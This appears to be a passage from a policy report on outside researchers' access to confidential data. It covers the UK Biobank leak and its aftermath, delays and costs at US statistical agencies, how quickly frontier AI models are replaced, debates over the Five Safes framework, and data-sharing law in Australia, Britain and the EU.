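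Most of these accidents can be prevented simply by not giving researchers their own copies of the records. But about 1,500 institutions had been allowed to take copies before UK Biobank stopped most downloads. The committee found that about 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting data after their contracts ended, and that about 1,200 projects could lawfully keep theirs until various dates up to April 2027. UK Biobank can demand confirmation from an institution and audit it, but it has no contract with a stranger who copied a file from GitHub. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute says it is too late for data that has already leaked online.

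### Whether anyone can identify a participant

UK Biobank's main reassurance is that the leaked records do not include participants' identities. Its chief executive, Collins (2026), wrote in a message to participants about the GitHub leaks that after 14 years there was no evidence that any of them had been "unwillingly identified". The committee repeats the claim but makes an exception for people who cooperate.

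The exception comes from a Guardian test in which a volunteer agreed to let the newspaper look for their record in leaked data. Reporters found what appeared to be the volunteer's extensive hospital history using only a month and year of birth and details of one major operation, according to Lead Pakistan's copy of the Guardian article, *Confidential health records from UK BioBank project exposed online*.

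A month and year of birth and one uncommon operation can be enough to single out a participant in UK Biobank. Its participants were born over about 34 years, or roughly 400 months, so a file on 400,000 people contains about 1,000 born in an average month. If one person in 1,000 has had a particular operation, only about one person in the file will match both the birth month and the operation.

The match is much less certain if the searcher doesn't know whether the person took part in the study. If one in 50 people of the right age joined, then for each participant who matches the two facts, about 49 people outside the study would match them too. A searcher who picked a name from the wider population would usually be wrong. UK Biobank's claim that a stranger would find identification difficult is therefore stronger in this case.

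However, a husband, a former colleague or a journalist may well know that someone took part, and may know about the operation. medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) makes this point, arguing that "deidentified" only means you can't find a person you don't know. The volunteer's consent doesn't weaken the test, because the two facts would have led to the same record if somebody else had supplied them.

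The Guardian's result is hard to reconcile with the committee chair's claim, made in a letter, that researchers do not receive even indirectly identifying information. UK Biobank makes identification harder by removing exact dates of birth, rare occupations and doctors' free-text notes, and by blurring locations, but a birth month combined with an operation is still indirectly identifying. Elsewhere, the report acknowledges that a motivated person could identify somebody using other public information.

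The report also converts the absence of known cases into a rate of less than 1 in 500,000 over 14 years. Measuring such a rate would require finding out what had happened to each participant's record, which nobody has done. A person who identifies a neighbour has little reason to tell UK Biobank, and the neighbour may never find out. The committee recognises that "hard evidence" on the risk is scarce and recommends commissioning research. Charles Swanton, a cancer researcher who uses the data, thinks UK Biobank should repeat this research as AI models improve.

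There is no public evidence that any participant has suffered because someone identified them in this data, but the incident damaged trust. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact (about 0.04 per cent) had confirmed that they were withdrawing from the study. A similar number, 166, left after earlier reports about researchers in China. Many participants first heard of the listings from the news, and UK Biobank found that this upset them more than anything else about its response.

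### Closing and reopening the platform

UK Biobank suspended the whole platform on 23 April, at the government's request. It also banned the Second Xiangya, Beijing Chao-Yang, China-Japan Union and Tongji hospitals, though it may reconsider the bans on the two involved in the unexplained listing. Britain's Information Commissioner opened a separate inquiry into whether anyone outside UK Biobank had committed a crime.

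UK Biobank at first expected to reopen in early May. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reported that UK Biobank planned to strictly limit the size of exported files and monitor them daily. A limit low enough to stop someone from exporting 200 megabytes of health records would also have blocked legitimate work, since a study that tests 10 million genetic variants and reports 50 bytes on each produces 500 megabytes of results.

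By June UK Biobank had decided to keep the platform closed until it had an output check. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, then announced a phased return from September. Researchers would at first be able to analyse data but not download results. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. The date for the automated check is uncertain. UK Biobank had said in April that it would be ready around the end of 2026, but under the committee's more detailed timetable, developers would finish it between April and June 2027.

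According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, and the public bodies that supply health records had to approve it, before anyone could return. Each project and institution also had to be up to date with its training, annual reports and deletions. This gives UK Biobank much more leverage over the 700 institutions that had not confirmed deletion, at least those that want to use the data again.

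UK Biobank did not restore researchers' access in September. On 22 October Collins wrote that an independent cybersecurity company had found that the platform met its security requirements, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control the health data (Caixin, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查*, 2026). By 26 November the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) described the dataset as reopening and invited researchers to a talk on 16 December about the stages of the reopening, but did not say when researchers would regain access. UK Biobank was still refusing applications for new projects and hoped to accept them again in late 2026.

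SC Media, summarising a report in The Register, lists the new controls:

- staff check files before researchers can download them
- researchers must log in with a second form of identification as well as a password
- the platform logs them out after 15 minutes without activity
- UK Biobank restricts data transfers
- people who have not removed participants' data from their private code collections stay locked out.

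UK Biobank is also blocking uploads from untrusted sources, which should make it harder to bring in software that disguises or extracts records. The second form of identification will stop someone who has guessed or stolen a password. It will do less to stop a researcher from lending her account, because she can also share the code from her phone. The manual check is the most important change because it applies to whoever is using the account.

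### What a clean record proves

Even if the reopened platform completed 1,000 projects and UK Biobank found no incident in any of them, this would not prove that the new controls work. A small risk of an incident in each project could easily produce that result, and statisticians have a simple way to calculate how large the risk could be.

Let p be the chance of an incident in one project. If the projects are independent, the chance that n of them all pass without an incident is

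(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher risk would make the clean record a surprising piece of luck.

| Projects without an incident | Upper bound on the risk per project | Incidents this would allow in the next 1,000 projects |
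|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3 |

After 1,000 projects without an incident, the true risk could still be as high as 0.3 per cent per project, or about three incidents in the next 1,000. That might be acceptable for a service whose typical incident exposes a single table, but much less so for a company that could lose a whole model in one theft.

The calculation also assumes that the service would notice every incident. If it notices only one in ten, the bound becomes ten times as high:

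p = 3/(n × 0.1)

For 1,000 projects, that is 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. Nobody knows the right figure for UK Biobank before April 2026, but it was probably well below one, since UK Biobank's monitoring found none of the three listings. A service can improve its estimate by testing itself, for example by asking trusted researchers to try to smuggle invented records out in their results and counting how many attempts its checkers catch.

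The assumption that projects are independent matters just as much. Thousands of UK Biobank projects used the same platform, and from mid-2024 all of them could export altered records in the same way. A long run of projects without incident could have meant only that nobody had found this weakness yet. Once one person found it, others could copy the method, and the risk to every project would have risen at once.

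## Waiting times, costs and uptake

The controls that protect confidential records also make them slow and expensive to use. An economist who applies for the Census Bureau's data will probably wait five or six months before she can log in. If she is studying factories that closed ten years ago, the delay is annoying, but her question will still be worth answering. The delay would matter more to academics studying an AI model's weights, because AI companies often release a new model within that period.

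### Where the months go

Researchers submitted 1,191 applications through the American portal between its launch in December 2022 and the end of 2025, including 317 in 2025, according to NCSES. On average, the agencies decided within their time limits. But those limits cover only the review, and the Census Bureau's advice to applicants describes the wait that follows.

| Stage | Time | What the figure is |
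|---|---|---|
| Drafting the proposal | Varies, with several redrafts | Outside the official count |
| Review, one agency | 53 days | Average for 2025; the limit is 84 |
| Review, several agencies | 129 days | Average for 2025; the limit is 168 |
| Review that also needs an outside body's approval | 196 days | Average since the launch; no limit |
| Security clearance | At least 3 to 4 months | Advice to applicants |
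| Preparing files the researcher brings in | About 6 weeks | Typical time |
| Checking results | 6 weeks | Advice to applicants |

Clearance starts only after approval. A researcher who needed one agency's data in 2025 would have waited about 53 days for a decision and another 90 to 120 for clearance, or 143 to 173 days in total. The economist may wait longer because her linked records of employers and employees draw partly on state governments' files. If a state has to approve her project, the review alone takes 196 days on average, and she would start work nine or ten months after applying.

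These averages probably make the system look faster than it is. NCSES leaves out withdrawn applications, and the portal automatically withdraws any that have been inactive for six months, so the figures can't show how many people gave up. The averages also hide differences between applicants. NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2023* (2024) reports that in the portal's first year, agencies took an average of 55 days to approve an application and 111 to reject one. It attributes much of the delay to one agency's trouble with the new system.

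Some researchers passed the review but still couldn't start. The tax authority's Statistics of Income Division approved projects in 2024, but a freeze on personnel work prevented it from bringing the researchers in, and the projects were still on hold at the start of 2026. In July 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, short of resources, suspended access to all but six of its datasets. It cancelled nearly all the projects that used the suspended datasets, including some already under way. The remaining six attract about 80 per cent of applications to the agency, so most future applicants are unaffected. A published time limit did not help the researchers whose projects were cancelled.

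The Census Bureau starts a project's official term only when someone on the team first logs in, so the wait for access doesn't use up approved research time. Once the economist has results, she waits again. If her paper needs three rounds of output checking at six weeks each, she will wait 18 weeks for clearance. She can get a faster answer by asking to release only each effect's sign and whether it is statistically significant, which may be enough to discuss with a co-author but not to publish in a journal.

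British health researchers have similar complaints. Ben Goldacre's 2022 review for the government, *Better, Broader, Safer*, called for fewer duplicate approvals and a small number of shared secure environments. Cathie Sudlow's 2024 review, *Uniting the UK's Health Data*, found that access could still take months or years and recommended a national health data service for England. In April 2025 the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, announced up to £600 million for such a service. The service will save researchers time only if the bodies that hold the records accept a single shared approval instead of requiring their own as well as the service's.

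### What access costs

The American agencies charge separately for data, clearance and the use of a laboratory. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* explains who charges for what, and BEA, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and NCHS's *Fees and Invoicing* give current prices. (NCHS is the National Center for Health Statistics.)

| Charge | Amount |
|---|---|
| BEA data | $7,644 per project in the first year, about $2,000 in each later year |
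| NCHS data | At least $3,000 per project, plus $750 for an amendment and $1,500 to continue beyond three years |
| Clearance, for some NCHS users | $1,800 per person |
| Preparing a dataset about people for linkage | At least $25,000 |
| Laboratory access, for researchers outside a consortium | Usually $15,000 to $20,000 a year |

Universities near a research data centre can join a consortium that shares the centre's costs, and their researchers usually pay no access fee. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) puts the cost of a three-year project with BEA data at about $12,000 for a researcher at one of these universities and $57,000 to $72,000 for a researcher at a university outside the consortium.

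The Census Bureau doesn't charge researchers directly for its own data. But its partner institutions reimburse it for administrators and output checking, and they may recover the money through access fees, which researchers outside a consortium can end up paying.

### Who uses the services

Few economics papers use confidential census data, but those that do are unusually influential. Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026), in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, examined 91,570 articles that economists based in the United States published between 1991 and 2019, and found that only 589 used the data. The share rose from 0.21 per cent in 1991 to 1.27 per cent in 2019. These papers were 50 per cent more likely to appear in one of the five leading journals than other papers by the same authors. Using the data probably explains part of the difference, although economists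 may also save their best ideas for projects that take this much trouble.

The authors tended to be well established. In 59 per cent of the papers that used the data, at least one author had already published in a top-five journal, compared with 38 per cent of papers that didn't. The papers that used the data were also slightly more likely to have an author from a top-ten department (42 per cent, compared with 35 per cent of the rest).

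Nagaraj and Tranchero have better evidence that access itself affects research. They followed 10,060 economists who work with data, comparing those whose university gained a research data centre with similar economists elsewhere. A centre on campus more than doubled the use of confidential data, though from a low base, and raised publications in leading journals by about 18 per cent. Some of the gain went to economists who never used the data but learned from colleagues who did.

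Nagaraj and Tranchero examined whether the increase arose because productive universities were better at getting centres. They learned from interviews that the National Science Foundation wanted to spread centres around the country, and Stanford had to wait until 2010 because Berkeley already had one nearby. Elsewhere the timing depended on accidents such as a change of university leadership. They also found no sign that universities had been hiring more or becoming more productive just before a centre opened. These findings make it much more likely that the centres caused the increase, at least in economics.

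Use of the centres falls with distance, by more than half within 50 miles. One administrator told the researchers that an hour's commute was enough to stop someone from ever applying. Economists with grants can pay a research assistant to obtain clearance and work in the laboratory for them. Most users more than five miles from a centre have outside funding.

Remote access should help, but Nagaraj and Tranchero's data end in 2019, just as the Census Bureau began offering it, so they can't show how much. It is also unclear whether projects with tax data qualify. The bureau's application page, revised in June 2026, excludes them, while its older page on remote access allowed most data combined with tax records. If the newer page is correct, the economist will have to do all her work in the laboratory.

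The American government has tried to find out which potential users its research data centres are not reaching. *Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*, from America's DataHub Consortium, describes a $499,406 project at the University of Michigan to survey possible users outside the leading research universities. In slides with the same title, Castro (2024), an adviser to the research data centre programme, reported that 62 per cent of the 125 consortium members were universities in the top American category for research activity, and only 3 per cent were in the category below.

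Castro's preliminary results suggest that remote access would be popular. Academics rated the usefulness of online access at an average of 4.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for in-person access. Many people know little about the service. At institutions that mainly serve minority students, 29 per cent of respondents said they could easily find information about it, compared with 55 per cent at predominantly white institutions, where only 38 people responded.

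Better computers won't attract people who see no reason to apply. Fewer charities and government bodies took part in the survey than the researchers had hoped, and America's DataHub Consortium reports that these groups didn't seem to find the service relevant to them. Some academics found the offer of mentoring condescending, because they were already trained researchers. An AI company that announced a scheme for outsiders and waited for applications could have the same problem, and the people who responded would probably be those who already had friends at the company.

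### How long a frontier model stays current

If the three academics had applied to study Claude Opus 4 when Anthropic released it on 22 May 2025, under a procedure as slow as the Census Bureau's, they would have received approval on 14 July after an average review. They would then have needed clearance, and could have started between 12 October and 11 November. Anthropic released the next model, Opus 4.1, on 5 August, before they could have begun.

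If the academics then needed ten weeks for the experiments and six for output checking, they could have published between early February and early March 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, so the academics' paper would have described a model that already had two or three successors.

Other releases from the same period give a similar result. The table assumes that an outsider applies on the day a model is released. It compares a newcomer, who needs 143 to 173 days, with someone who already has clearance and needs only the 53-day review.

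| Model | Release date | Days until its successor | Newcomer | Already cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 75 | Too late | 22 days left |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 111 | Too late | 58 days left |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 73 | Too late | 20 days left |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 97 | Too late | 44 days left |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 29 | Too late | Too late |

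The newcomer misses all five releases. Someone with clearance can start on four of them, but would have between 20 and 58 days before the next one, which is not enough time for a ten-week project.

A late result can still be useful. Some of these successors were modest upgrades, and customers often keep using an older model for months. If the academics discovered that brief fine-tuning destroys the internal signal for a false answer, other researchers would want to know that long after the company had replaced the model. But the finding would come too late to influence the release of the model the academics studied, and it might not apply to the latest one.

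The company should therefore let the academics finish their work on the approved version and repeat the experiment on its successor without applying again, much as the Census Bureau adds new years of an approved dataset. Comparing the two models' recordings could reveal changes in training, so the company could keep the recordings in separate workspaces and let the academics compare only their final accuracy figures.

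### Which remedies work

Judging by the table, the company would save the most time by vetting people before they have a project. British accreditation already works this way, since a researcher keeps it from one project to the next. American clearance can also carry over. NCHS doesn't charge its clearance fee to researchers whose status is still active.

But agencies have to trust each other's checks. In its report for 2023, NCSES complained that agencies didn't accept one another's security training, so researchers had to take similar courses several times. It made 14 recommendations, including a "researcher passport" that would let people carry their credentials between agencies. Two years later, NCSES was still planning to investigate how to combine the training. AI companies would find a shared passport easier to create while their schemes are small, before each has developed its own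 course and reasons to keep it.

The company could also approve standard types of project in advance. For example, it could let any accredited researcher use its own tool to record activations on factual questions, up to a fixed amount, without a full review. Census Bureau staff can similarly check a request's positive and negative effects quickly when it fits a pattern they know to be low-risk. Fine-tuning would still need individual review because so much depends on the training examples.

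Time limits help only when the custodian has enough staff to meet them. A company's limit should run from the first complete application to the day the researcher can start work, so that the company can't approve a project promptly and then leave the researcher waiting for an engineer. The company should also publish how many applicants withdrew and how long they had waited. Otherwise it could improve its average waiting time by letting difficult applications lapse.

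Researchers can use the wait to develop their code on practice material, such as OpenSAFELY's dummy records or an open-weight model, although this doesn't shorten the wait. If the academics arrived with working code, they might need three weeks on the closed model instead of ten. Three weeks would fit into the time left to a researcher with clearance in three of the five cases above, and would be one day too long for Opus 4.5.

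Output checking is harder to speed up because skilled checkers are scarce. *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (2021) suggests automating the checks with a validation server. Researchers would submit an analysis, and the server would run it on the confidential records and return results with a controlled amount of noise added. This could also spare researchers long trips to a research data centre, the nearest of which was 417 miles from one author's home.

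The server would use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect a result. Each result uses up some of a fixed allowance, and in the simplest version the amounts add up:

total privacy loss = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

Here each ε measures the privacy loss from one result. If a researcher has an allowance of 10 and each regression uses 0.5, she can run 20 regressions before the server stops her. Nobody needs to check the results before she sees them, because the limit holds whatever the records contain.

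The noise makes the answers less accurate, and the Department of Commerce's 2026 ban on noise infusion could prevent the Census Bureau from releasing them. An AI company would have a more basic problem, because differential privacy limits what a result reveals about one record, and the company's secrets, such as the number of layers or a method for disabling safeguards, don't belong to any single record. The allowance wouldn't measure how much a result reveals about those secrets, so people would still have to read the findings.

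### How a well-staffed company could be faster

The statistical agencies may be a poor guide to what an AI company could achieve, because the company has more money and would probably admit far fewer people. Companies have already moved faster for evaluators they chose. METR's access at Anthropic began about a month after the company's promise, and Transluce was due to start at OpenAI about three months after Altman's promise. We can't infer from either case how long an unknown academic would wait, because the companies already knew these organisations and didn't have to sort through applications.

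A small scheme wouldn't need many staff. If a company accepted 40 projects a year, and each took 15 working days of review, preparation and output checking, the work would take 600 days, or about three full-time employees. The company could easily pay their salaries. It shouldn't charge academics for access, because fees would favour the well-funded laboratories that already dominate the research data centres. Computing time could be a bigger constraint, since academics would compete for chips with paying customers and the company's own researchers.

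Researchers all want the newest model, so they would probably apply at the same time, and three employees would still struggle to keep up. If 20 of the 40 applications arrived in the week of a release, the team would need 20 weeks to finish the 300 days of work. The last applicants would wait longer than any of the five models in the table stayed current. The company could avoid most of that queue by vetting researchers and approving their methods before the release, leaving only the choice of layers and the final technical checks until the model is ready.

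## Criticism of the Five Safes and its use in law

UK Biobank had measures under each of the Five Safes, but people still exported its participants' records unchecked. Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, three academics in Australia, had warned six years earlier that the framework allowed failures like this. *Not fit for Purpose* (2020) argued that an organisation could follow the framework and call its arrangements safe without meeting any standard. Chris Culnane and Benjamin Rubinstein were among the Melbourne researchers who had exposed the weakness of Australia's published billing records. Felix Ritchie and Elizabeth Green replied in 2023, a year after Australia put the Five Safes into national law.

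### Whether "safe" is a yes-or-no answer

Culnane and his co-authors object first to the word "safe". A custodian could make its users perfectly safe only by admitting nobody, and its data perfectly safe only by deleting them. Any other arrangement carries some risk, and people will approve it more readily if it is called "safe" than if it is called "low risk". Culnane and his co-authors compare the custodian to a cyclist who puts on a helmet and checks her lights and bell, which helps, but whose main danger is a careless driver. The custodian's main danger is that somebody will link the data it released to another dataset.

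Green and Ritchie call this a straw man, because they see each of the five controls as a scale. They are right about what the framework means, but many of its users have understood it differently. Green and Ritchie report that organisations began treating each "safe" as a test to pass in the early 2010s, and that one British government body calls itself "Five Safes compliant", a claim they consider meaningless. If people who run services keep making this mistake, the name is part of the cause.

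### No measure and no minimum

Security engineers try to state what an attack would require. An encryption standard, for example, may treat a key of a certain length as secure until a certain year against an attacker with a certain amount of computing power. Culnane and colleagues complain that the Five Safes has nothing similar and doesn't favour strong technical measures over weak ones. Each organisation sets its own standards, even if it has no experience of doing so or is under pressure to share data.

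Green and Ritchie, who describe the framework as "an empty structure, by design", answer that no such number would mean much. Software can calculate the chance of identifying someone in a file to many decimal places, but the result depends on the analyst's guesses about what the attacker knows, wants and has time to do. Nobody can calculate the chance that an approved user will sell information. They add that people tend to trust numbers more than words, even when the numbers are poor, so a false score could do harm.

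This is a good argument against an overall safety score. Engineers can estimate how much computing it takes to break an encryption key, but not how readily a postgraduate will borrow a colleague's password. However, a custodian can adopt minimum standards without measuring risk. For example, an inspector could easily find out whether someone other than the researcher checks every file before it leaves, and UK Biobank would have failed that test. Green and Ritchie mention a British project that is trying to define such "red lines", including a rule that anything released without restrictions must be fully anonymised.

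### Making weak de-identification look acceptable

The critics' third complaint is that a custodian can call its data safe after using a method that attackers know how to defeat. One such method is k-anonymity, which alters a file until each person shares their identifying details with at least k − 1 others. Suppose k is 3, and three men in their fifties from the same county look identical in a health file. If all three have diabetes, a neighbour who knows that one of them is in the file learns his diagnosis without working out which row is his. Differential privacy limits how much a person's record can reveal about him, whatever the neighbour already knows, but the Five Safes gives a custodian no reason to prefer it.

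Green and Ritchie blame poor implementation. They make up a bad plan that covers all five headings. In it, the custodian decides that it needs no ethics review because it will admit only people it trusts, and that it needn't reduce the detail in the data because its staff couldn't find anyone they knew in the file. Green and Ritchie admit that this plan uses the Five Safes. Applying the framework properly would have shown that the Australian billing release was unsafe, since a public file has no other controls to make up for weak de-identification. But the framework wouldn't have stopped officials who believed that the file was anonymous.

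Culnane and colleagues go too far when they say that a strong method such as differential privacy removes the need for the Five Safes, because somebody still has to decide how much privacy loss to allow. The statistician James Bailie, whom Green and Ritchie cite, noted that the most efficient choice depends on the other controls. A custodian might reasonably allow more privacy loss for trained researchers in a locked room than for a public website.

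### Graphic equaliser or house of cards

Some supporters compare the five controls to the sliders on a graphic equaliser, which can be adjusted separately. Culnane and colleagues instead compare them to a house of cards. Applicants describe their own projects, so a dishonest applicant can make a bad project look good. She can also photograph the screen of a remote desktop and, where researchers prepare their own outputs, disguise what she takes out. Wrongly trusting one person may therefore defeat the controls on projects, settings and outputs too.

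Green and Ritchie agree that the controls depend on each other, and criticise another author for assuming that they don't. But when critics of the Five Safes describe the controls as independent, they are quoting the Australian Bureau of Statistics, one of the framework's most prominent users.

Whether one failure disables the other controls depends on who operates them. At OpenSAFELY, two staff check the files whether or not the researcher is honest, so the check still works if vetting wrongly approved her. At UK Biobank, the rule against exporting records relied on the researcher to obey it. A custodian can therefore test its design by assuming that one approved user is a thief and listing the controls that would still work.

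### Risks that change after approval

The critics also say the framework assesses risk only once, even though a researcher's motives may change, one project's results may feed into another, and a newly published dataset may make old records easier to identify.

Green and Ritchie partly answer this criticism. They teach researchers to treat collecting, processing and analysing data as separate problems, and they count disposal of the data as part of a safe project. A custodian can also ask the five questions again at any time. But none of the questions covers when to do so, and answers that are right one year may be wrong five years later. This is the weakest part of the reply, but the remedy is simple. Every approval should have an expiry date and a list of events that trigger an earlier review.

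Files that have already left the custodian's control are much harder to reassess. UK Biobank claimed that even its earlier model, sending researchers copies of the data, was aligned with the Five Safes. The framework allows licensed downloads if the custodian removes some detail first, but UK Biobank's copies included dated hospital diagnoses. Readers could conclude from the claim that UK Biobank had considered the framework's five subjects, but not that it had made good decisions about any of them.

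### More safes, or different names

Several groups have tried to fix the framework by adding to it. The Australian Computer Society proposed the additions in the first four rows of this table, a British alliance of health data organisations proposed safe return, and two legal scholars proposed safe law.

| Proposed addition | What it covers | Green and Ritchie's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe organisations | Whether the organisation has sound procedures and follows them | Already part of safe people |
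| Safe lifecycle | Archiving, and changes in sensitivity over time | Could help to connect the stages of a project |
| Safe outcomes and safe use | The effects of using the results | Overlap with projects and outputs |
| Safe response | Dealing with accidents | Part of normal planning, though a heading might make organisations face it |
| Safe return | Sending results back so that doctors can identify and treat a patient | A wider kind of output |
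| Safe law | Obeying the law as an absolute requirement | Already part of safe projects |

Green and Ritchie warn that extra headings blur the boundaries between the existing ones and encourage turf wars. Culnane and colleagues also oppose them, because they think the framework is unsound and more headings won't fix it. Both are probably right, but there is a good case for adding "safe response". UK Biobank's participants were most upset that they had heard about the listings from the news, and none of the five headings covers how a custodian will tell people about a leak. Still, a legal duty to notify participants would achieve more than a sixth heading.

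Others would change the names. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and Mexico's statistical office call the elements "secure", which has the same drawback as "safe". The economist Julia Lane prefers "safe exports" to "safe outputs". Her term would suit an AI company because it clearly covers recordings and probes as well as published findings.

Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, compare the framework with contextual integrity, a theory in which privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the setting it came from. It describes each flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject, type and terms. Bailie and Gong match these to the Five Safes and find ambiguities in both frameworks. The comparison helps to explain the objection to NHS England's Foresight model, since training it on records supplied for Covid research changed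 the terms on which doctors had shared them.

### The Five Safes in Australian law

South Australia was the first to put the framework into a statute. Section 7 of its Public Sector (Data Sharing) Act 2016 lists the Five Safes as "trusted access principles" for government agencies that share data. The state had no general privacy law for its public sector, only a Cabinet instruction. Culnane and colleagues feared the framework would weaken people's rights wherever it replaced privacy law, and South Australia had less law than most states to prevent this.

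The national Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022 avoids that problem. It lets federal bodies share data with accredited governments and Australian universities to deliver services, inform policy or carry out research. It overrides many secrecy rules but leaves the Privacy Act in force. The Act drops the word "safe" and sets out five data sharing principles.

| Principle | What it requires |
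|---|---|
| Project | An appropriate project that should serve the public interest, with ethical review where appropriate |
| People | Access only for people with appropriate qualifications, affiliations or expertise |
| Setting | An appropriately controlled environment with reasonable security |
| Data | Appropriate protections, and no more data than the purpose reasonably needs |
| Output | Only the agreed output and whatever the parties need to produce it |

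Almost every line depends on what is "appropriate" or "reasonable", and the custodian and the user mainly decide that between themselves. They must then write an agreement that meets just under 70 requirements in the Act and its two codes, although many apply only to certain projects.

Green and Ritchie expected the Australian programme to become a benchmark, but hardly anyone has used the Act. By September 2025 the National Data Commissioner, who oversees it, had about 40 staff and had accredited 40 organisations, according to the Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025). Federal bodies had registered only eight agreements, all with one another and all for a single collection of linked data about disability. The agencies behind that project said they would stop using the Act for it because the Act was too difficult to use. In an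 informal survey in 2024, 19 federal agencies reported more than 11,000 data sharing agreements made outside the Act.

Mondaq's *The future of the Data Availability and Transparency Act* reports 41 accredited organisations in March 2026, so the scheme had gained almost no members in the previous six months.

### Why the Act failed

Stephen King, the independent reviewer, concluded that the Act had not achieved its objectives. He blamed its complexity and the freedom it gives custodians. A custodian may refuse a request for any reason. It must give its reasons in writing, but nobody can overturn the decision. If several bodies control the same data, any one of them can block a request.

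Monash University told the review that federal agencies had refused to use its secure environment even though the Commissioner's office had accredited it. Researchers there waited three months for an answer to some requests, and the agency then told them to start again under its own procedure. Custodians also had little to gain from agreeing to requests, because the benefits of a successful project went to the researchers and the public, while the custodian paid for the work and took the blame if anything went wrong.

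King didn't blame the Five Safes and recommended keeping them. Most people who commented thought they were a suitable way to assess risk. But he observed that the Act had embedded them in a set of detailed rules, so they weren't working as principles. The Act's record is therefore little evidence against the framework, though it does show that a legislature can adopt the Five Safes without opening much data to researchers. It provides even less evidence about security, because custodians shared so little data under the Act that hardly any could have leaked.

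King made 15 recommendations and considered three essential. Parliament should keep the Act only if the Act is amended, rewrite its rules around principles, and require custodians to agree to requests unless they have a reasonable, reviewable ground for refusal. A researcher could ask a senior official, and then the Commissioner, to review a refusal. King also suggested a "safe harbour", which would protect custodians that followed the rules from liability if a user then misused the data.

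The Act will expire on 1 April 2027 without new legislation, and King thought it should expire if Parliament wouldn't make the essential changes. The government presented his report to Parliament on 3 March 2026, and a later Department of Finance briefing said a response was being developed. In June 2026, the Office of the National Data Commissioner's *Statutory review of the DAT Act* still described the government as considering its response.

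### More specific duties in Britain and the European Union

Britain also had a law that became outdated. When Ritchie devised the framework in 2002, the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 governed researchers' access to the ONS's business records. Its drafters had assumed that officials would use the records only to produce tables of totals, so the ONS needed long legal negotiations to let academics analyse them. A 2007 Act created the status of "approved researcher", and the Digital Economy Act 2017 created accreditation for projects, people, settings and outputs. The 2017 Act let the level of detail in the data depend on the other four, as Ritchie recommends.

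The British Act also uses broad principles, but the UK Statistics Authority judges whether a project and a secure environment meet them. A university therefore can't accredit its own server.

The European Health Data Space Regulation, which entered into force in March 2025, goes further. A national health data access body decides who may use health records for research, and hospitals and other holders must then supply the data. Researchers work in a secure processing environment, whose operator has specific duties:

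- It must admit only people named in the permit, each with an individual account.
- It must show them only the data that the permit covers.
- It must keep records of who had access for at least a year.
- It must let them download only non-personal data.

The access bodies must also arrange regular audits, including some by outsiders.

| | Australia, 2022 Act | Britain, 2017 Act | European Health Data Space |
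|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the controls? | Mainly the custodian and the user | UK Statistics Authority | National access body, with audits |
| May the holder refuse? | For any reason | Yes | No general right to refuse |
| Where do researchers work? | In an "appropriately controlled" setting | With an accredited processor | In a secure processing environment |

UK Biobank's old platform, which let researchers export participants' records, would plainly breach the European rule on downloads, but an operator under the Australian Act might persuade itself that such a platform was appropriately controlled. Most of the European rules on research don't apply until March 2029, so nobody knows yet how well they will work or how long researchers will wait for access. King found no overseas law like Australia's that was completely effective.

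### The case for principles in a rule on weight access

A legislature that wanted AI companies to admit outside researchers could require "appropriate" access and "reasonable" security. A law like this could last for decades. It would suit companies with one small model or dozens of large ones, and they could adopt better protections as soon as engineers invented them. A more detailed law written in 2023 might have listed ways of querying a model but omitted the training records and monitoring logs that evaluators ask for now.

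However, the company would be judging itself. It could decide that its weak security was reasonable and that a critic's project was inappropriate, and a researcher would find it hard to prove otherwise. Green and Ritchie propose accreditation, in which an outside body approves the people, projects and systems in advance. They accept that this takes more discussion than fixed rules, and that applicants may complain of uneven treatment. Accreditation would also need inspectors who understand how a frontier model runs.

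### The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules tell everyone in advance what they must do. An inspector can check, without debating what is reasonable, whether a company kept its logs for a year, and a researcher can find out whether she qualifies before she spends months on an application. Green and Ritchie think such rules work best when the law can define its terms clearly. Their example is a British law that makes it a crime, with a few exceptions, to try to identify people in de-identified data.

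Technical numbers are much riskier to put in a statute. Suppose a law limited exports to 10 megabytes a day for all projects together. A thief would need centuries to export a one-terabyte model at that rate. If companies later learned to fit the same dangerous abilities into 10 gigabytes, the thief would need less than three years, and the company would still be obeying the law. The limit might also block harmless results from larger models.

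### Combining them

A legislature could put duties that are unlikely to change into the statute, let a regulator update technical details, and leave unusual cases to judgement.

| Subject | Fixed in the statute | Updated by the regulator | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | Someone other than the researcher checks every file | Size limits and permitted file types | Whether publishing a finding would be dangerous |
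| Logs | The company keeps them for a set period | Which events they must record | Which unusual events to investigate |
| Security | Outsiders test it regularly | Methods of testing and isolating machines | Whether a new method is as good as the standard one |
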